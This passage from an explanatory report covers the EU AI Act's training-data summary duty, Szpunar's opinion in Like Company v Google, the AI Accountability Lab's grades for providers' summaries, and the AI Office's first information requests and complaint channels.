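The presumption raises practical problems, though. A company may struggle to prove that a work is absent from trillions of words of text, especially if the work also circulates in excerpts or under other titles, or if the company has deleted the original data. Claimants with no evidence could bring many cases. It is also unclear what would trigger the presumption. Parliament linked it to the obligations "set out in this resolution", which may include the itemised list. If they do, a provider that filled in the Commission's template perfectly would still face the presumption.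 Hardly any company could compile a complete list, so the presumption would apply almost automatically.

Proof of use is also not proof of infringement. If the text and data mining exception covers AI training, the presumption would matter mostly for works with a valid opt-out and for pirated copies. Parliament wanted to go further and asked the Commission to examine payment for past uses, but opposed a global licence in exchange for a flat fee.

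Parliament was milder about the Code, welcoming the "direction of travel" of its copyright chapter while noting shortcomings. It also asked for regular updates to the Code, the guidelines and the template.

### The Commission's copyright review

The Commission is separately reviewing EU copyright law. It invited evidence for an impact assessment, which normally precedes a legislative proposal, and then held a consultation that closed on 3 November 2026. The review could reopen the 2019 directive and its exception as well as the disclosure rules, so it could weaken rightsholders' position as well as strengthen it.

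CCIA, the technology companies' association, opposed the rightsholders in its response to the consultation, as did the Lisbon Council, a Brussels think tank whose paper Meta funded. Some consumer advocates also oppose tighter rules. In its June 2026 reply to the call for evidence, the consumer group Euroconsumers (2026) argued for a broad text and data mining exception. It said that mining finds patterns in works rather than copying them for people to enjoy, and that copyright has historically adapted to new technology.

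That is an argument against requiring permission, but it does little to justify secrecy. As long as rightsholders can opt out, a broad exception makes disclosure more important.

### *Like Company v Google*

On the day the consultation closed, Szpunar delivered his opinion in the Like Company case. Like Company, which runs Hungarian websites, accused Google of training Gemini on its articles and of reproducing them in the chatbot's answers between June 2023 and May 2024.

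Like Company's example shows how little a chatbot's answer can reveal about training. A user asked Gemini to summarise an article about a singer who wanted to bring dolphins to the lake. *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Gemini described a pool, with exact measurements, that the article never mentioned. Gemini can also fetch web pages while it answers, so even an accurate summary would not have shown that Google trained on the article. Szpunar accepted that the chatbot had presumably used the company's articles in its answers, but saw no such basis for the claim about training.

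Rightsholders can cite this as an example of their problem with evidence, but it is an imperfect one. The period in dispute ended more than a year before the duty to publish a summary took effect. Better evidence might not have saved the claim either. Like Company relied on the press publishers' right, which covers the "online use" of publications, and did not claim copyright in the articles. Szpunar's second reason for calling the training questions hypothetical was that training is not an online use. An author suing for copyright infringement would not face that obstacle.

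Szpunar's view is that the text and data mining exception generally covers training, though not necessarily in every case, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's Spanish-language press release *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026). He cautioned that some of his views on the hypothetical questions were provisional.

The headline of Reuters' *Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot may breach copyright rules* (2026) fits the adviser's view of live answers better than his view of training. The adviser, Szpunar, gave Google most of what it could have wanted on training, but he thought a chatbot's live answers could infringe publishers' rights if it got around a paywall or copied an article's wording so closely that readers no longer needed the original.

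His conditions did give rightsholders some help, and *EuGH-Gutachten* (Cornelißen, 2026) sets them out in detail. Under them, companies may not train on material from obviously illegal sources, such as pirate sites and shadow libraries (large online collections of pirated books and papers). Robots.txt is a valid opt-out, and a reservation in a website's terms of use could also be enough if current crawlers can reliably interpret it. That would give rightsholders more choice than the coalition saw in the Code's third draft.

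Cornelißen reported that Szpunar referred rightsholders to the public summary under the AI Act as a way to check whether a company has respected an opt-out. His reading of the law therefore relies on the document that the coalition considers inadequate. A summary may disclose that a company claims to follow robots.txt and that it scraped a particular domain, but it will not show whether the company skipped the pages that the owner had reserved.

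The Court of Justice often follows its Advocates General, though it does not have to. The judges began deliberating in November 2026 without setting a date for the judgment.

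## What have AI companies published, and what has the AI Office done about it?

After the duty to publish a summary took effect in August 2025, the best-known companies kept releasing new models without publishing anything that followed the template. The AI Office could not yet fine them.

OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, Google launched Gemini 3 in November, and the French company Mistral launched its 3-series models in early December. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) quoted what the three companies had written about their training data, a short passage each. Google mentioned the same kinds of source as the template, including crawled pages, licensed data and user data, but gave no datasets, domains or sizes. Open Future argued that all three companies, as signatories of the Code of Practice, had explicitly acknowledged the duty they were neglecting.

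Open Future suggested two reasons for the delay. Companies could safely wait for a rival to publish first. They may also have been reluctant to admit that they all train on much the same material, which is whatever public data they can get. In that case, their lists of scraped domains would be nearly identical and give away no trade secrets. Nobody outside the companies has seen these lists, so this is a guess, and it conflicts with xAI's claim that developers gain an advantage by finding sources their rivals have missed.

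### How the AI Accountability Lab grades a summary

The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin collects and grades the summaries. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) set out the method in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* and applied it to the few documents they could find in January 2026. They first checked model pages, legal pages and technical reports for summaries from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral and xAI, and found none.

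The researchers did find four documents labelled as public summaries, all from smaller developers. They also graded a "data summary" that Microsoft had posted with its Phi-4 model because its structure resembled the template, though they were unsure whether Microsoft meant it as a public summary.

The method breaks the template into 242 questions, such as whether the provider gives its name and whether it gives its contact details. A sufficient answer earns one point, a partial answer half a point and an insufficient answer nothing. The researchers gave more weight to the questions they considered important, such as those about specific data sources. They combined the answers into two scores. "Transparency" measures whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct. "Usefulness" measures whether people can find the document, understand it and act on it.

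| Model | Provider | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 92.9% (A) | 97.1% (A+) |
| Bielik v3 11B Instruct | SpeakLeash | 88.0% (B+) | 71.1% (C+) |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87.0% (B+) | 94.7% (A) |
| SmolLM3-3B | Hugging Face | 82.5% (B+) | 86.0% (B+) |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33.3% (D) | 24.5% (F) |

Microsoft's document left out whole sections. In reply to a question about its data sources, the company wrote that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information".

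*How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026) argues that if small teams can complete a summary, well-funded laboratories can too. That is hard to dispute on money and staff, but the small developers also had less to disclose. Bria AI, for example, trained its model only on licensed data, about which the template requires very little information.

### From 39 summaries to 80

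The large companies began to publish as enforcement approached. OpenAI dated its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) 29 July 2026, four days before the AI Office gained its enforcement powers. On 7 August, AI Accountability Lab published the first count after the deadline, *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). By early December, the lab had found 80 summaries and judged that another 46 models needed one (*GPAI Training Transparency*).

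Between August and December the number of summaries the lab found doubled, but the number missing rose slightly faster, so the share of models with a summary, among those the lab thought needed one, fell from about 66% to about 63%. Microsoft published 20 of the 80 summaries, many of them for its small Phi models. Google has the most missing, with 14, followed by Anthropic with six and OpenAI and IBM with four each. The lab has found no summaries from IBM.

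The lab calls its list of missing summaries preliminary, and some entries are debatable. OpenAI published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol. The lab accepts that one document could be enough if Sol is a version of Luna without significant differences. OpenAI wrote in its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that the disclosures cover "all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle". The lab criticises Google for using one document for a whole family of models, because training can differ considerably between them.

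A missing summary may also be lawful. Maynard points out in *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record* that the duty depends on whether a company has placed the model on the EU market, and that older models have until August 2027 to comply. Maynard could not find a summary for Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, but for that reason did not call its absence a breach.

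In August the lab had found only one Chinese provider with a summary, MiniMax. By December it had also found summaries from ByteDance, DeepSeek and Tencent. These were the lab's grades in early December for a recent model from each of the largest providers:

| Provider | Model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | Nemotron 3 and 3.5 | B | C+ |
| Amazon | Nova 2 Lite | C+ | C+ |
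| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | C+ | C |
| Microsoft | MAI Code 1.1 Flash | C+ | C |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | C+ | D+ |
| Mistral | Mistral Large 3 | C | C |
| xAI | Grok 4.5 | C | C |
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 | C | D+ |
| Meta | Muse Spark | C | D+ |
| ByteDance | Seed 2.0 Pro | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V4 | D+ | D+ |

Smaller developers still receive the highest grades. Pleias received an A+ on both measures for its Baguettotron and Monad models, and Apertus kept its A and A+. Microsoft's Phi-4 still has the lowest grades.

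### What the grades leave out

The grades measure more than compliance. Blankvoort and colleagues counted the template's optional fields as if they were compulsory, to reward companies that volunteer extra information, so a provider could answer every required question fully and still lose points. Providers could also lose points for presentation. Hugging Face did because readers could not easily save a copy of its web page.

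Developers that scrape nothing can score well more easily, because the lab ignores follow-up questions that do not apply to them. Apertus and Bria 3.2 both scored 100% for transparency on scraped data, though neither had any scraping to describe. According to Maynard's comparison, Bielik's was the only one of the four labelled summaries from January to report a crawler. Bielik's summary scored 84% for transparency on scraped data and 51% for usefulness.

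The scoring also depends on judgement. One researcher scored each document and a second checked the result, which is less rigorous than having both score it separately. Gahntz had earlier co-written the Open Future and Mozilla proposal for a much more demanding template, so the lab's idea of a good summary may be stricter than the Commission's.

The percentages are also only approximate. The paper defines the overall score as the average of the section scores, but SmolLM3's section scores for usefulness average about 70%, while its published overall usefulness score is 86%.

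The lab wrote in August that most providers were trying to "box-tick their way out" of their obligations. Low grades such as Cs do not prove this, or that a company broke the law. A compulsory question left unanswered is much better evidence, and the lab found one that nearly every large provider should have answered.

### Which websites did they scrape?

According to AI Accountability Lab, none of the summaries found by early August named specific websites in the template's list of scraped domains.

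In its summary for Claude Opus 5, for example, Anthropic (2026) described how its crawlers treat paywalls and passwords, linked to more information about them, and gave the collection period as March 2024 to July 2026. It said the crawlers may encounter "most forms of publicly available online data". The template asks for domain names, but Anthropic's answer begins with kinds of content, such as technical documentation.

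*Claude Opus 5*, AI Accountability Lab's notes on the model of that name, says that Anthropic adequately described its crawlers but not the content they collected, and that Common Crawl was the only dataset it named. The lab found no domains in Anthropic's answer. It mentioned that Reddit had sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly scraping users' comments, but readers can't tell from the summary whether Reddit was among the sites crawled.

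OpenAI's answers about scraping seem to have a similar weakness. In its paper *GPT-5.5*, AI Accountability Lab scored them 73% for transparency but only 24% for usefulness.

The Swiss AI Initiative did not list websites for Apertus either. According to Maynard, the Initiative said it had used public datasets and had not run its own crawler, so the template did not require a domain list. A blogger can search those datasets for her site's address to see whether Apertus could have been trained on it, but she has no comparable way to check Anthropic's own crawl.

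Naming a dataset helps less if the provider does not say which version it used. Common Crawl regularly releases new collections of web pages, and the lab found that most providers said they had used it without specifying which collections. If the blogger found her site in one collection but not in another, she would still not know which one the company had copied.

Some companies also left out details. Mistral did not name its crawlers, so website owners who wanted to opt out could not look for them in their server logs or block them by name. Microsoft wrote that it "may use" certain methods to filter illegal content, so readers cannot tell whether it did.

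The summaries contain some new information. Meta, OpenAI and xAI each reported using all six kinds of data in Maynard's comparison: public datasets, licensed data, other private data, their own crawls, user data and synthetic data. Google left three of the six questions unanswered, so it may or may not have used those kinds of data.

The size ranges were much less informative, because six of the 11 models Maynard compared were in the top range for text. Those six included both GPT-5.5 and SmolLM3, a small model with only three billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training).

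Rightsholders learn more from the part about opt-outs and illegal content. In the lab's assessments of Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5, Anthropic and OpenAI each scored 90% for transparency on that part. xAI did not sign the Code's copyright chapter but says it honours opt-out signals.

### How the companies explained themselves

In January 2026 Google and OpenAI told the news outlet Euractiv that they were working on understanding the requirements, according to Blankvoort and colleagues. Mistral did not reply. The final template appeared late, so some delay was reasonable, but five months later the explanation was less convincing, particularly from companies with large legal departments.

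OpenAI now links to its summaries from a help page on the AI Act, where it says it publishes them in accordance with its obligations. Its broader statement, *Advancing responsible AI across Europe*, called for a "pragmatic, proportionate and risk-based approach" and for rules flexible enough to adapt as the technology advances, but did not explain why a summary should omit domain names. The Commission had already weighed trade secrecy, the obvious defence, when it decided to require the list.

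### The AI Office's first requests

On 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect, the AI Office sent its first formal requests to providers. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the requests were titled "Simple request for information" but were not so simple. Mätzler describes the AI Office's approach before August as very cooperative.

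The EU sent information requests to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to a Commission spokesman (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). The questions covered safety, security and how companies train their models. Some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they prevent theft and misuse. The requests followed several widely reported hacking incidents involving AI models.

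In an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner responsible for technology, said the AI Office had separately asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. The office chose developers that had not published the training-data form or had not answered its informal questions about copyright. Virkkunen did not name them, and Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral did not immediately say whether they had received requests.

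Under those criteria, a company that had published a vague summary and answered the AI Office's emails might not have received a copyright request. The first round is therefore weak evidence of whether the AI Office will accept summaries that don't list domain names.

Companies are legally required to answer the Commission's requests. If a company does not answer, the Commission can send a further request, and the company risks a fine for failing to reply if it ignores that too, Euractiv reported. The Commission can also evaluate a model itself or tell a provider to take specific measures. As a last resort, it can fine a provider for breaking the underlying rules.

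The requests may have persuaded some companies to publish, since the lab found its first summaries from ByteDance, DeepSeek and Tencent after early August. But the timing alone does not prove this, because enforcement had also just begun, companies kept releasing new models, and the lab kept searching.

### Who can complain?

Rightsholders have no dedicated complaint form. Individuals and organisations can use the European Commission's *AI Act Complaint Tool*, but the Commission excludes complaints about Articles 53 to 55, which include the requirements for a training-data summary and a copyright policy.

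A second channel does accept complaints about those articles, but only from "downstream providers", meaning companies that build AI systems on someone else's general-purpose model. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) requires complainants to explain why they qualify. A novelist would not qualify, but a newspaper that had built a chatbot on a company's model might. The newspaper would then be complaining about its own supplier. It would also have to give its name, and the supplier could gain access to the file, according to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*.

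A third channel takes anonymous reports from people with a professional connection to a provider. An employee who knew their company had ignored opt-outs could use it, and would probably have better evidence than any author.

As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have announced any decision or fine over a public summary, and no rightsholder appears to have publicized a formal complaint about one.
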